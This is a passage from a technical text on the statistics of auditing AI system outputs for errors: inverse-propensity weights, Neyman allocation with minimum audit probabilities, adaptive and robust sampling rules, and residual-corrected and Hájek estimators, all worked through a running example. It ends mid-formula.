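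Missing information limits any estimator. If there are k unflagged errors, each with an independent probability π of being audited, the auditor misses them all with probability (1 − π)^k. At π = 0.01, this probability drops to 0.05 or less only when k reaches 299. A run of design C that finds no unflagged error is therefore compatible, at the 5% level, with any number of them up to 298. At π = 0.05, the limit is 58. If the 200 flagged errors are known, the overall error rate could be from 2.0% to 4.98% at π = 0.01, and from 2.0% to 2.58% at π = 0.05.

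Changing the formula does not help, because the audit record is the same whether the unflagged outputs contain no errors or 298 that the auditor missed. Any estimator gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 1.49 percentage points in one of them. The auditor can narrow the gap only by checking more unflagged outputs or by making an assumption about them that the audit has not tested.

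A similar limit applies to the variance. For a fixed audit rule, Gao and colleagues state a lower bound on the variance that an estimator can achieve in large samples, which goes back to Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao:

(1/n) · (Var(m(X)) + E[σ²(X)/π(X)]).

Here m(X) is the error rate among outputs with observables X, and σ²(X) is the variance of Y among them, which equals m(X)(1 − m(X)). The bound holds for estimators that don't rely on assumptions about how the error rate depends on X.

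If the flag is the only observable in the running example, m is 0.20 for flagged outputs and 0.01 for unflagged ones, and σ² is 0.16 and 0.0099 respectively. The bound gives standard errors of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.95 points for designs A, B and C. The simple weighted estimate is close to these bounds, with standard errors of 0.54, 0.46 and 0.96 points. Design C is imprecise mainly because it collects little information about unflagged outputs. An estimator could improve on these bounds only by using observables that predict errors more accurately than the flag, which would reduce σ².

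### Basu's elephant

The classic objection to inverse-probability weights is a story from Basu's *The Circus Example* (1971). A circus owner needs a rough total weight for 50 elephants and wants to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that an elephant called Sambo was of average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this plan cannot give an unbiased estimate because it involves no random selection. They compromise by drawing one elephant at random, with a probability of 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the other 49.

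The draw picks Sambo, and the owner is happy until the statistician explains that the selected elephant's weight must be divided by its probability of selection. The estimate for the whole herd is therefore Sambo's weight times 100/99. Had the draw picked Jumbo, a big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200. The weighted estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01. Its mean equals the true weight, 4 + 196 = 200 tonnes, but as *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) points out, the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample. Design C has a milder form of the same weakness.

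One reply is that the sampling plan was at fault. Strief and Meeden note in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that the weighted estimator works best when the values are roughly proportional to the selection probabilities. The elephants' weights were similar, but their probabilities differed by a factor of 4,851. Strief and Meeden tested the estimator by drawing 500 samples of 50 from an artificial population of 2,000 units whose values rose with their probabilities, and the average error was 4.6. They then added 400 to every value without changing the probabilities, so the two were no longer roughly proportional, and the average error rose to 9.0. Design C's audit probabilities are also out of proportion, because it audits flagged outputs 91 times as often as unflagged ones when flagged outputs are only 20 times as likely to be errors.

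Jaroslav Hájek answered Basu with a different estimator, which divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. With a sample of one elephant, the inverse-propensity weight cancels, and the estimate for the herd is 50 times that elephant's weight. Di Zio, Liseo and Ranalli (2023), in *Bayesian Ideas in Survey Sampling*, remark that Basu's statistician could have kept his job by using this estimator. Strief and Meeden's simulation also supports normalizing the weights. Rescaling them to sum to the population size gave an average error of 5.05 with or without the added 400. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses Hájek's estimator for experiments with unequal audit probabilities because small probabilities produce large weights. This introduces a slight bias but lowers the variance.

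Dividing by the sum of the weights helps more in the circus example than in design C, where it would change the standard error from 0.96 points to about 0.97. It helps when the values are all of similar size, as with the elephants. In an error audit almost all the values are zero, and the estimate varies mainly because the auditor may or may not find one of a few heavily weighted errors.

Basu's story might also lead an auditor to drop the weights altogether, which can bias the estimate. Datta and Polson examine a Bayesian estimator of this kind that is close to the plain average of the observed values. Small probabilities do not inflate its variance, and in their simulations it had the smallest error of the four estimators they compared when the chance of observing a value was unrelated to the value. When the two are related, it has the same selection bias as the plain average of audited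 outputs, so under design C it would give about 18%.

Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, argues for using weights and predictions together. The owner's plan relies on the model that Sambo is still average. If such a model is exactly right, its estimate is better than the weighted one, and much better when the sample and the population are small. Otherwise, the weighted estimate is always more efficient beyond some sample size. The auditor of an AI system is in a stronger position than the circus statistician, with hundreds of audits instead of one weighing and the freedom to choose less extreme probabilities. But the audits that matter are those in the neglected group, and design C has only about 90 of them.

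### How an adaptive rule can keep errors hidden

The designs so far use audit probabilities that are fixed in advance. An adaptive rule can arrive at design C without anyone choosing it, because it lowers the audit probability wherever audits have found few errors. With fewer audits there, the auditor is less likely to find the errors that would show the reduction was a mistake.

Suppose the auditor starts the running example with design B and reviews the results after 1,000 outputs. If the audits have found no unflagged errors, the auditor switches to design C for the other 9,000; otherwise design B continues. Both designs require the same number of audits on average. The first 1,000 outputs contain about nine unflagged errors, and the auditor misses all of them with probability 0.95^9, or 0.63. The switch is therefore more likely than not, even though the unflagged outputs are not unusual.

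After the switch, the auditor misses all of the remaining 81 unflagged errors with probability 0.99^81, or 0.44. In about 28% of all runs, the auditor finds no unflagged errors at all, compared with 1% if design B is used throughout. Weighting keeps the estimate unbiased but cannot replace the missing audits, so the standard error rises from 0.46 to almost 0.8 points.

A rule that relies on a predictive model has the same problem. Zrnic and Candès observe that if a model's prediction for an item is correct, the ideal sampling probability is zero, because leaving that item unlabelled adds no variance. The auditor does not know which predictions are correct, and must estimate the model's error from its confidence or past record. Li and colleagues warn that the variance can "blow up" if this estimate is far too low, because items with large errors then have small sampling probabilities. Retraining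 the model on new audits corrects such a mistake only if those audits include some items that the model gets wrong.

Errors that appear partway through an audit are especially easy to miss. Suppose a software update raises the error rate among unflagged outputs from 1% to 3%, but the risk score does not change. The auditor finds the next unflagged error after about 740 outputs on average if the unflagged audit probability is 0.05, and after about 3,700 if it is 0.01. The rule does not increase the probability again until the auditor finds that error.

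Tax authorities face the same conflict between finding errors and measuring them. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of roughly 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It also audits returns selected for risk to collect unpaid tax, but does not use those audits for the estimate. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used returns from the random programme to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. A greedy rule, which always audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment and then retrains its model on the results, recovered money well. However, estimates of the average underpayment based on that model were substantially biased. Choosing even a small share of the audits at random greatly reduced the bias.

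Henderson and colleagues' method selects tax returns at random, favours the risky ones by an adjustable amount and uses inverse-probability weights to estimate the total. This guarantees an unbiased estimate, but its variance grows as the selection favours risky returns more strongly. To limit the variance, they include an option to set a minimum sampling probability for every group of returns.

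## Choosing the audit probabilities and their minimum

Designs A, B and C were arbitrary. The best audit probabilities minimise the variance of the weighted estimate for a given budget. That variance is (E[Y/π] − θ²)/n, and the auditor cannot change θ, so they should minimise E[Y/π]. Let m(X) be the error rate among outputs with observables X, and let b be the average audit probability that the budget allows, which is 0.10 in the running example. The problem is then to minimise E[m(X)/π(X)] subject to E[π(X)] = b.

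### Neyman allocation

Raising the audit probability of outputs with observables X lowers m(X)/π(X) at the rate m(X)/π(X)². This rate measures what one more audit of such outputs is worth. If it is higher in one group than in another, moving audits into that group reduces the variance. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same everywhere, so π(X) is proportional to √m(X). The budget determines the constant:

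π(X) = b · √m(X) / E[√m(X)].

Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality confirms that no other rule with the same budget does better:

(E[√m])² = (E[√(m/π) · √π])² ≤ E[m/π] · E[π] = b · E[m/π].

The two sides are equal only when π is proportional to √m. In the running example, √m is 0.447 for flagged outputs and 0.1 for unflagged ones, which gives audit probabilities of 0.33 and 0.074.

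| Design | Audit probability, flagged / unflagged | Value of one more audit, flagged / unflagged | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 / 0.10 | 20 / 1 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.55 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 4 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.91 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 100 | 0.96 |
| Neyman | 0.33 / 0.074 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 0.43 |

Under design A, an extra audit is worth 20 times as much on a flagged output as on an unflagged one. Under design C, it is worth about 400 times as much on an unflagged output as on a flagged one.

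Flagged outputs are 20 times as likely to be errors, but the best rule audits them only 4.5 times as often, because it sets π proportional to the square root of m. If π is proportional to m itself, then E[m/π] equals E[m]/b, the same value as under uniform auditing. Auditing in direct proportion to a perfectly accurate risk score therefore gives no more precision than uniform auditing. In the running example, that rule would set audit probabilities of 0.69 for flagged outputs and 0.034 for unflagged ones, and its standard error would be 0.54 points, the same as for design A.

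Some estimators subtract a prediction f(X) from each audit result and weight only the difference. The best π is then proportional to the square root of E[(Y − f(X))² | X]. If f(X) equals E[Y | X], this root is σ(X), the standard deviation of Y given X. For rare errors, this changes the best π only slightly, and the probabilities in the example become 0.31 and 0.077.

### Adding a floor and a ceiling

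The formula can give probabilities above 1. With a budget of 4,000 audits instead of 1,000, it would set 1.33 for flagged outputs. It can also give probabilities very close to zero. The auditor therefore needs the best rule among those that stay between π_min and 1, which is

π*(X) = min(max(√m(X)/τ, π_min), 1),

where τ is the number that makes the average of π* equal to b. Gao and colleagues prove this with σ(X) in place of √m(X), and the argument is short. For each X, consider the sum m(X)/π + τ²π. It falls until π reaches √m(X)/τ and rises afterwards, so π* minimises it within the permitted range. Averaging over outputs gives

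E[m/π*] + τ²b ≤ E[m/π] + τ²E[π]

for any permitted rule π. If that rule has the same budget, the τ² terms cancel, and E[m/π*] is the smallest possible value.

The inequality holds for each output separately, so it also covers rules that change with the history. Gao and colleagues conclude that an auditor who already knew σ(X) could not reduce the variance further by adapting to results. Adapting helps only because the auditor has to learn σ(X) during the audit.

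The auditor must compute τ after applying the limits. With 4,000 audits, the auditor checks all 1,000 flagged outputs because they reach the ceiling. This leaves 3,000 audits for the unflagged outputs, so each has a probability of 0.33. Raising low probabilities to the floor without lowering the others would push the expected number of audits above the planned total.

### What a wrong risk score costs

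Neyman allocation depends on the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so the auditor has to start from beliefs about them. For example, an auditor might know that 20% of flagged outputs are errors but misjudge the error rate of unflagged outputs, which is 1%.

| Believed error rate, unflagged | Audit probability, flagged / unflagged | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 / 0.091 | 0.46 |
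| 1% | 0.33 / 0.074 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 0.61 / 0.043 | 0.49 |
| 0.01% | 0.83 / 0.019 | 0.71 |

The auditor can underestimate the unflagged error rate by a factor of ten and still get a better estimate than uniform auditing would give. Underestimating it by a factor of a hundred makes the estimate clearly worse than under uniform auditing, and the auditor would expect a standard error of 0.17 points, less than a quarter of the real one. Overestimating the rate is much safer, since even an auditor who believes unflagged outputs are as risky as flagged ones would only end up auditing uniformly.

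A floor of 0.05 on the audit probabilities limits the loss of precision from wrongly believing that the error rate among unflagged outputs is 0.01%. With this floor, 450 audits go to the unflagged outputs and the remaining 550 to the flagged ones. This is design B, and it reduces the standard error from 0.71 to 0.46 points. If the belief had been right, the floor would have raised the standard error only from 0.17 to 0.19 points.

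### How to choose the floor

The floor should depend on how many errors the auditor is willing to miss in the least-audited group. Setting the chance of missing all k errors in that group, (1 − π_min)^k, to 0.05 and solving gives

π_min = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k.

The auditor needs a floor of 0.033 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 90 unflagged errors. The next table compares five floors for an auditor who believes the unflagged error rate is 0.01%.

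| Floor | Unflagged errors needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Audits reserved for unflagged outputs | Standard error if the belief is right | Standard error if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 149 | 180 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.033 | 90 | 297 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 450 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 0.075 | 39 | 675 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 900 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

A floor of 0.033 is enough to find one error but not to measure the error rate well, because an average of three audited errors gives a noisy estimate. Raising the floor to 0.05 barely reduces precision if the risk score is right and prevents most of the loss of precision if the score is wrong. A floor of 0.10 uses the whole budget, so every output has the same probability of being audited.

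Starting from an error rate r is often easier than starting from a count. A group of N_g outputs with error rate r contains rN_g errors, so the floor is about 3/(rN_g), and the group receives about 3/r audits regardless of its size. An auditor who would be concerned by a 1% error rate among the safest-looking outputs should reserve about 300 audits for them. If the stream is ten times as long, the floor can be one-tenth as high.

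By the same arithmetic, an auditor can easily miss errors in a small group even with a floor. Suppose 500 of the unflagged outputs are in one language. With a floor of 0.05, the auditor checks 25 of them on average, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one error only if at least 59 of the 500 are wrong, an error rate of almost 12%. To detect lower error rates in that language as reliably, the auditor needs a higher floor for it.

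Gao and colleagues set the minimum audit probability to 0.05 for budgets of 10% to 20%, and to 0.025 for a budget of 5%, because the minimum has to be below the average audit probability, which equals the budget. A low minimum also widens confidence bounds that depend on the range of the weighted values, which is another reason to avoid one when using such bounds.

### Learning the probabilities during the audit

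After their uniform start of at least 30 human labels, Gao and colleagues estimate σ(X) from the earlier audits. Their rule then has four steps:

1. Fit a model m̂ that predicts the human label from the observables, by minimising the weighted squared error Σ (A_s/π_s)(Y_s − m̂(X_s))² over past outputs. Fit a second model to the squared label in the same way.
2. Subtract m̂(X)² from the second model's prediction and take the square root, or use zero if the difference is negative. The result is σ̂(X), the estimated spread of the human label.
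3. Find the τ for which the clipped probabilities, averaged over all past outputs, come closest to b.
4. Give the next output the probability σ̂(X)/τ, clipped to the floor and the ceiling, and draw.

The weights in step 1 matter because the audited outputs are mostly risky ones. A simple model cannot fit every kind of output, and without weights it would fit the heavily audited kinds at the expense of the rest. Step 3 requires no labels, and the auditor knows the observables of every output, so the calculation can use the unaudited outputs too. When the label is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, squaring does not change it, so σ̂(X) is the square root of m̂(X)(1 − m̂(X)).

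In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and refitted them every 50 items. They prove that if the fitted models converge to the truth, the estimate has the same large-sample variance as under the ideal rule with the same minimum audit probability.

Thirty labels are too few to start from when errors are rare. In the running example, there is a 41% chance that none of the first 30 uniform audits finds an error, and a 76% chance that none finds an unflagged error. The model may then estimate the unflagged error rate as zero, and the rule would give those outputs the minimum audit probability. Gao and colleagues did not have this problem because the average human label in their data was between 0.5 and 0.62. For rare errors, the auditor can start with a longer uniform phase or raise the early estimates. An old way to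 raise them is to add one imaginary error and one imaginary correct output to each group. After 27 audits of unflagged outputs find no errors, this gives an estimated rate of 1/29, or 3.4%, which is too high, but overestimates do little harm.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) follows an earlier algorithm by Zrnic and Candès that spreads the audits evenly over a stream of outputs and caps each audit probability at the number of audits left under that schedule. The cap can reach zero if the auditor gets ahead of schedule, so an auditor who uses one should keep every probability at or above the floor, even when the cap is lower.

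### Judge uncertainty and judge disagreement

Instead of learning the audit probabilities, one could audit wherever the automated judges are unsure or wherever they disagree. Gao and colleagues tested both shortcuts in a simulation with 10,000 items, three judges and a 20% audit budget. They made the human label much harder to predict for a fifth of the items. They changed only the audit rule, kept the estimation method the same, and repeated each version 500 times.

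Their learned rule needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform auditing to reach a confidence-sequence width of 0.06, and it nearly matched a rule that used the true σ(X). Auditing by judge uncertainty did about as well as uniform auditing, while auditing by judge disagreement did markedly worse.

The missing square root may explain part of the result for uncertainty. Gao and colleagues measured uncertainty as J(1 − J), where J is the average judge score. This is the variance of a yes-or-no label that is 1 with probability J, but the best rule uses its square root, the standard deviation. Even perfectly calibrated judges would therefore give no gain over uniform auditing if no audit probability reached the floor or the ceiling. The judges in the simulation were also uncalibrated, and their scores hardly depended on the feature that made some items hard to predict.

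Setting audit probabilities by judge disagreement can give a less precise estimate than uniform auditing, because varying the probabilities increases the variance when they are unrelated to the error rate. Suppose an auditor checks half of the outputs with probability 0.15 and half with 0.05, and the two halves have the same error rate. The average of 1/π is 13.3, compared with 10 for uniform auditing at 0.10, so E[Y/π] is a third higher. Judges can disagree because of their own noise, which is unrelated to whether a human would find an error. They can also agree on a wrong answer, and a disagreement rule rarely selects those cases for audit.

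For outcomes with two classes, Zrnic and Candès predict the more likely class and audit in proportion to 2·min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one class. If p is accurate, min(p, 1 − p) is the chance that the prediction is wrong, so this rule also uses the error probability instead of its square root. For numerical outcomes, they train a separate model to predict the size of the error, |Y − f(X)|, which is on the right scale. They advise training it on data that the predictor wasn't trained on, because the predictor looks more accurate than it is on its own training data.

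### Mixing with uniform auditing

The simplest safeguard is to average the targeted probability with the uniform one:

π_mix(X) = (1 − λ)π(X) + λb.

Ma and Candès report that Zrnic and Candès used λ = 0.5 in their implementation. The mixture keeps the same budget and prevents any audit probability from falling below λb. E[Y/π] is then at most 1/λ times its value under uniform auditing, however bad the risk score is. With λ = 0.5, the standard error is at most about 41% higher than under uniform auditing.

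In the running example, an equal mix of uniform auditing and the rule that assumed a 0.01% error rate gives audit probabilities of 0.47 and 0.059, and reduces the standard error from 0.71 to 0.44 points. Mixing the correct Neyman rule with uniform auditing raises its standard error only from 0.43 to 0.44 points.

The best λ depends on how good the risk score is, and Li and colleagues estimate λ from data. They compare several paths from a targeted rule to the uniform one and recommend the geometric path, in which π_λ(X) is proportional to π(X)^(1−λ). This gives the targeted rule at λ = 0 and the uniform rule at λ = 1. If the auditor starts with probabilities proportional to an accurate risk score, the probabilities at λ = 1/2 are proportional to the square root of the risk, which is Neyman allocation. An intermediate λ can therefore work better than either the targeted or the uniform rule.

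To choose λ, Li and colleagues fit a model ê²(X) of the expected squared prediction error and search for the λ that minimises

(1/n) Σ ê²(X_i) / π_λ(X_i).

This fails if the same model also set the targeted probabilities. When π is proportional to ê, the search always returns λ = 0, because by the model's own estimate the targeted rule is already optimal. Li and colleagues therefore assume that ê² may be wrong by an amount ε_i for each item, where the sum of the squares ε_i² is at most c². They choose the λ that performs best under the worst such mistake:

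minimise over λ the maximum over ε of (1/n) Σ (ê²(X_i) + ε_i) / π_λ(X_i).

The worst mistake has a simple form. The sum is linear in ε, so the largest increase comes from making ε_i proportional to 1/π_λ(X_i), which puts most of the hidden error where the rule audits least. The maximum equals the original sum plus

(c/n) · √(Σ 1/π_λ(X_i)²).

This extra term penalises small probabilities. With c = 0 there is no penalty, and as c grows the rule approaches uniform auditing.

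Suppose the auditor in the running example believes the 0.01% error rate but allows for estimated rates typically being off by one percentage point. The procedure then chooses λ ≈ 0.6 and audit probabilities of about 0.33 and 0.075, which are almost exactly optimal. This example is favourable because the allowance matches the actual mistake. An allowance ten times smaller gives probabilities of 0.59 and 0.045 and a standard error of 0.48 percentage points, which is still better than uniform auditing.

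Li and colleagues tested the method by measuring its effective sample size, the number of uniformly chosen labels that would give the same variance. On the Pew survey, where a poorly trained predictor had made targeted sampling less precise than uniform sampling, the robust rule had a larger effective sample size than both. In another test on the same survey, they collected an initial set of labels to fit ê and set the targeted probabilities in proportion to ê. When this set was small, the targeted rule had a much higher variance than uniform sampling. The robust rule was never worse than either, and moved from nearly uniform towards targeted sampling as the initial set grew.

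In a simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, the error model estimated half the true error in one region and too much elsewhere. The effective sample size was 1,213 for the targeted rule and 1,491 for the robust one, compared with 1,400 for uniform sampling. On three text-labelling tasks, the rules used the confidence that GPT-4o stated in its own answers. Overconfident answers received very small audit probabilities, and targeted sampling often gave wide intervals. The robust rule was almost never worse than the alternatives.

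The result is guaranteed to be no worse than either end of the path in large samples, provided the estimated λ approaches the best one. Li and colleagues choose c by cross-validation, testing each candidate on labels held out from the fitting. They concede that a poor choice of c can leave the rule too close to uniform or too far from it.

### Smoothing the rule with OPAL

Ma and Candès replace the fixed mixing constant with a smooth curve. Their method, OPAL, makes the audit probability a function of a single uncertainty score U:

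π(U) = exp(−Σ β_j h_j(U)).

The h_j are spline functions, smooth pieces that join to form a flexible curve, and the coefficients β_j determine the curve's shape. OPAL chooses the β_j that minimise the estimated variance while keeping the probabilities at or below 1 and the expected number of audits within the budget. The problem is convex, so standard software reliably finds the best solution. Outputs with similar scores receive similar probabilities, which prevents one badly estimated score from producing an extreme weight.

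Ma and Candès also apply the rule to comparisons between groups. In 19,596 chest X-ray records, they estimated the odds ratio of an enlarged heart between patients under and over 40. Only about a fifth of the patients were under 40. Their variance formula implies that, before any limits apply, a patient under 40 should be about seven times as likely to be checked as an older patient whose prediction is equally uncertain. An auditor comparing error rates between two languages would likewise need different probabilities from one estimating the overall rate.

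With 10% to 20% of the records labeled, OPAL's effective sample size was up to nearly three times the number of labels. The baseline for this comparison used uniformly chosen labels and no predictions, so the figure includes what the predictions contribute. OPAL also did better than a half-and-half mix of uncertainty-proportional and uniform sampling, and its estimates varied less over 500 repetitions.

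Smoothing protects against noise in individual scores, but it protects less when a whole range of scores is wrong, because OPAL derives the variance it minimises from the same predictions. The running example has only two scores, and a smooth curve can pass through any two points, so an auditor who believed the 0.01% error rate would again get audit probabilities of 0.83 and 0.019. OPAL's constraints don't set a minimum audit probability above zero, so the auditor should add one.

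### When scoring an output also costs money

The rules so far assume that the auditor has a risk score for every output. If each score costs money, the auditor also has to decide how many outputs to score. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) choose this number and the audit probabilities together in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. Their estimator starts from the judge's predictions for the scored outputs and corrects them with weighted audits.

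Let c_g be the price of a judge's score, c_h the price of a human audit and MSE the judge's average squared error. If every scored output has the same audit probability, the best value is

p = √[(c_g/c_h) · MSE / (Var(Y) − MSE)].

When the judge's scores are cheap and accurate, the auditor should score many outputs and audit few of them. If the judge's MSE exceeds Var(Y) · c_h/(c_h + c_g), the best audit probability p is 1, and the judge is not worth using. When the probability may differ between outputs, the best probability is again proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, capped at 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the constant of proportionality to minimise cost multiplied by variance.

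Suppose that in the running example each score costs one cent and each audit costs twenty cents, and we use the error rate in each group as the prediction. Scoring 10,000 outputs and auditing 1,000 of them costs $300. With the best probabilities for that plan, the standard error is 0.41 points. The cost-aware rule audits every flagged output and 28% of the unflagged ones. For the same $300, it scores 3,750 outputs and audits about 1,310 of them, which gives a standard error of 0.37 points.

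This option is useful when the auditor wants the system's long-run error rate and has not yet obtained the scores. If the scores already exist, ignoring some of them saves nothing. The rule also depends on quantities that the auditor does not know in advance, a cold-start problem that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe as a practical difficulty.

### Fixed quotas for each group

If all the outputs already exist, the auditor can divide them into groups, or strata, and fix the number of audits in each. The estimate is the average of the groups' audited error rates, weighted by group size. An error found in a group of N_g outputs with n_g audits counts as N_g/n_g errors, so this is still inverse-propensity weighting. Because the number of audits is fixed, it matches the budget exactly and adds no noise to the estimate.

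Quotas improve precision only modestly over independent draws when errors are rare. In the running example, the best quotas are 309 flagged and 691 unflagged audits. With these quotas, the estimated error rate for these 10,000 outputs has a standard error of 0.38 points, compared with 0.39 for independent draws under Neyman allocation.

Quotas proportional to group size are a cautious alternative, because a wrong risk score cannot distort them. They would give 0.47 points in the example, compared with 0.51 for uniform auditing with independent draws. In the MMLU-Pro experiment of *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, switching from proportional quotas to Neyman quotas computed from every group's true accuracy reduced the typical error only from 2.46 to 2.41 percentage points. Proportional quotas also minimise a worst-case error bound that depends only on the weights, whereas Neyman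 quotas minimise the variance.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example of such a design. Reviewers checked an automatic scorer on 84 outputs from each of two models. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they read all 8 outputs that the scorer had marked as exact or fuzzy matches and the 15 others with the highest overlap, then drew 20 of the remaining 61 at random. Outputs in the groups they read in full have a weight of 1, and those in the random sample have a weight of 3.05. The smallest audit probability is 0.33, so no single result can dominate the estimate. However, the random sample has at least a 95% chance of including a scorer mistake only if there are eight or more among the 61 outputs.

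Quotas set in advance do not adapt to the audit results. *Adaptive Stratified Active Statistical Inference* uses an initial exploration phase to learn a separate sampling rule for each group. It proves that this gives a lower large-sample variance than a single rule for all outputs, and reports narrower confidence intervals on real data for the same number of labels. Independent draws are still simpler for a stream with a continuous risk score, because the auditor does not have to define groups or know their sizes beforehand.

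## Reducing the variance with predictions and modified weights

After the auditor fixes the audit probabilities, the precision of the estimate still depends on how the estimate uses the audit results. The plain weighted estimate counts every unaudited output as zero, regardless of its risk score or judge's grade. The residual-corrected estimate, which statisticians call augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW), starts with a prediction for every output and uses the audits to correct those predictions.

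### Correcting a prediction

Let f(X_t) be the predicted probability that output t is an error. The residual-corrected estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [f(X_t) + A_t (Y_t − f(X_t)) / π_t].

Every output contributes its prediction, and an audited output also contributes its residual (the audit result minus the prediction) multiplied by the usual weight. Under design C, with a prediction of 1% for every unflagged output, an unaudited one contributes 0.01. An audited one contributes 0.01 − 0.01/0.01 = −0.99 if it is correct and 0.01 + 0.99/0.01 = 99.01 if it is an error.

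The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before. Given the history, the observables and Y_t, only A_t is random, and its mean is π_t. The mean of one term is therefore

f(X_t) + π_t (Y_t − f(X_t)) / π_t = Y_t.

The prediction cancels in expectation, so the estimate still averages θ however bad the prediction is, even if the judge mislabels every output.

The prediction for output t must not use output t's own audit result, but the auditor may refit the prediction model to earlier audits. Gao and colleagues do this, so they don't have to set any labels aside. Fitting a model to all the audits and then correcting it with those same audits would break the rule. A flexible enough model would reproduce every audited result, so all the residuals would be zero and the estimate would be the average prediction.

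The variance of one term has two parts. The outputs themselves contribute Var(Y). The random audit decision adds (Y − f)² · Var(A)/π², which equals (Y − f)²(1/π − 1). The total is the formula that Zrnic and Candès give:

Var(Y) + E[(Y − f(X))² (1/π(X) − 1)].

The best prediction is m(X), the true error rate among outputs with observables X. The expected squared residual is then σ²(X), the variance of the audit result given X. Since Var(Y) = Var(m(X)) + E[σ²(X)], the two E[σ²(X)] terms cancel and leave

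Var(m(X)) + E[σ²(X)/π(X)].

Divided by n, this is the lower bound from the discussion of small audit probabilities, so an ideal prediction attains it. For any other prediction, the expected squared residual is σ² + (m − f)², which adds a penalty of

E[(1 − π(X))/π(X) · (m(X) − f(X))²].

Gao and colleagues derive this penalty in a form that also allows the prediction to be rescaled, and show that it is at most (1 − π_min)/π_min times the average of (m − f)². A wrong prediction therefore adds the most variance where audits are rarest. Suppose the auditor predicts the flagged error rate correctly but predicts 5% for unflagged outputs instead of 1%. The factor (1 − π)/π is 9 for these outputs under design A and 99 under design C. The mistake raises the standard error from 0.50 to 0.52 points under design A and from 0.955 to 1.03 points under design C, which is worse than the 0.96 points that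 plain weighting would give.

### Why group averages help so little

Using each group's true error rate as the prediction lowers the standard error from 0.54 to 0.50 points under design A. Under design C, even these exact rates lower it only from 0.960 to 0.955 points.

Plain weighting is the residual-corrected estimate with a prediction of zero for every output. When errors are rare, zero is already a good prediction. It is only one percentage point too low for the unflagged group, and correcting that gap removes about 0.009 from a variance of 0.921 per output. Almost all of the remaining variance comes from σ² among the unflagged outputs, because the auditor cannot tell from a group average which 90 of the 9,000 are wrong.

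Suppose design C audits 90 unflagged outputs and finds no errors. The prediction implied 0.9 errors among them, so the correction removes 0.9/0.01 = 90 errors from the predicted 290. The estimate falls to 2.0%, the same as with plain weighting, although the prediction was exactly right.

Predictions reduce the standard error more when they distinguish likely errors from other outputs within the unflagged group. Suppose a second judge picks out 180 unflagged outputs, of which 72 are errors, and the other 8,820 contain the remaining 18. Using these rates as predictions reduces the standard error under design C to 0.80 points. Using the judge to choose audits reduces it further. If the auditor raises the audit probability of the 180 suspicious outputs to 0.5 and audits 88 fewer flagged outputs to compensate, the standard error falls to 0.46 points while the expected number of audits stays the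 same.

### Counting errors or counting correct outputs

An error rate of 2.9% means an accuracy of 97.1%, but plain weighting estimates the two with different precision. Under design C, the standard error is 0.96 percentage points for the error rate and 9.4 percentage points for the accuracy.

The difference arises because the number of audits varies. Design C audits 90 unflagged outputs on average, with a standard deviation of 9.4, and each audited output represents 100 outputs, or one percentage point of the total. Nearly all unflagged outputs are correct, so ten extra audits add about ten points to the estimated accuracy, which can easily exceed 100%. The same ten audits add only about 0.1 errors on average.

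The Hájek estimate, which divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights, corrects for this:

θ̂_H = Σ (A_t Y_t / π_t) / Σ (A_t / π_t).

Ten extra unflagged audits now increase the denominator as well as the numerator. The estimated shares of errors and correct outputs always add to 100%, so they have the same standard error. Residual correction achieves this too if the auditor predicts 1 − f for correctness when predicting f for error, because the residuals then only change sign.

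| Estimate (standard error in percentage points) | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting, share of errors | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Plain weighting, share of correct outputs | 2.96 | 4.13 | 9.39 |
| Hájek, either share | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Residual-corrected with true group rates, either share | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.95 |

The Hájek estimate θ̂_H equals the residual-corrected estimate that uses θ̂_H itself as the prediction for every output, because the weighted residuals then sum to zero. It does slightly worse than plain weighting for the share of errors under design C because it effectively predicts about 2.9% for the unflagged outputs. Their true error rate is 1%, which is closer to the zero that plain weighting effectively predicts.

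*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* treats both methods as uses of control variates. A control variate is a random quantity with a known mean that is correlated with the estimate. Here it can be the sum of the weights divided by n, which has mean 1. Subtracting γ times its deviation from that mean removes some of the estimate's noise, and the best γ is the covariance between the estimate and the control variate, divided by the variance of the control variate. A γ fixed in advance adds no bias, but one computed from the same audits adds a small bias because it is correlated with the deviation it multiplies. Under the paper's conditions, the variance with a computed γ still approaches the variance with the best γ as the sample grows.

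The division in the Hájek estimate adds a bias for the same reason. For independent draws, Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, approximate it as

−Cov(Y, π̄/π) / (expected number of audits),

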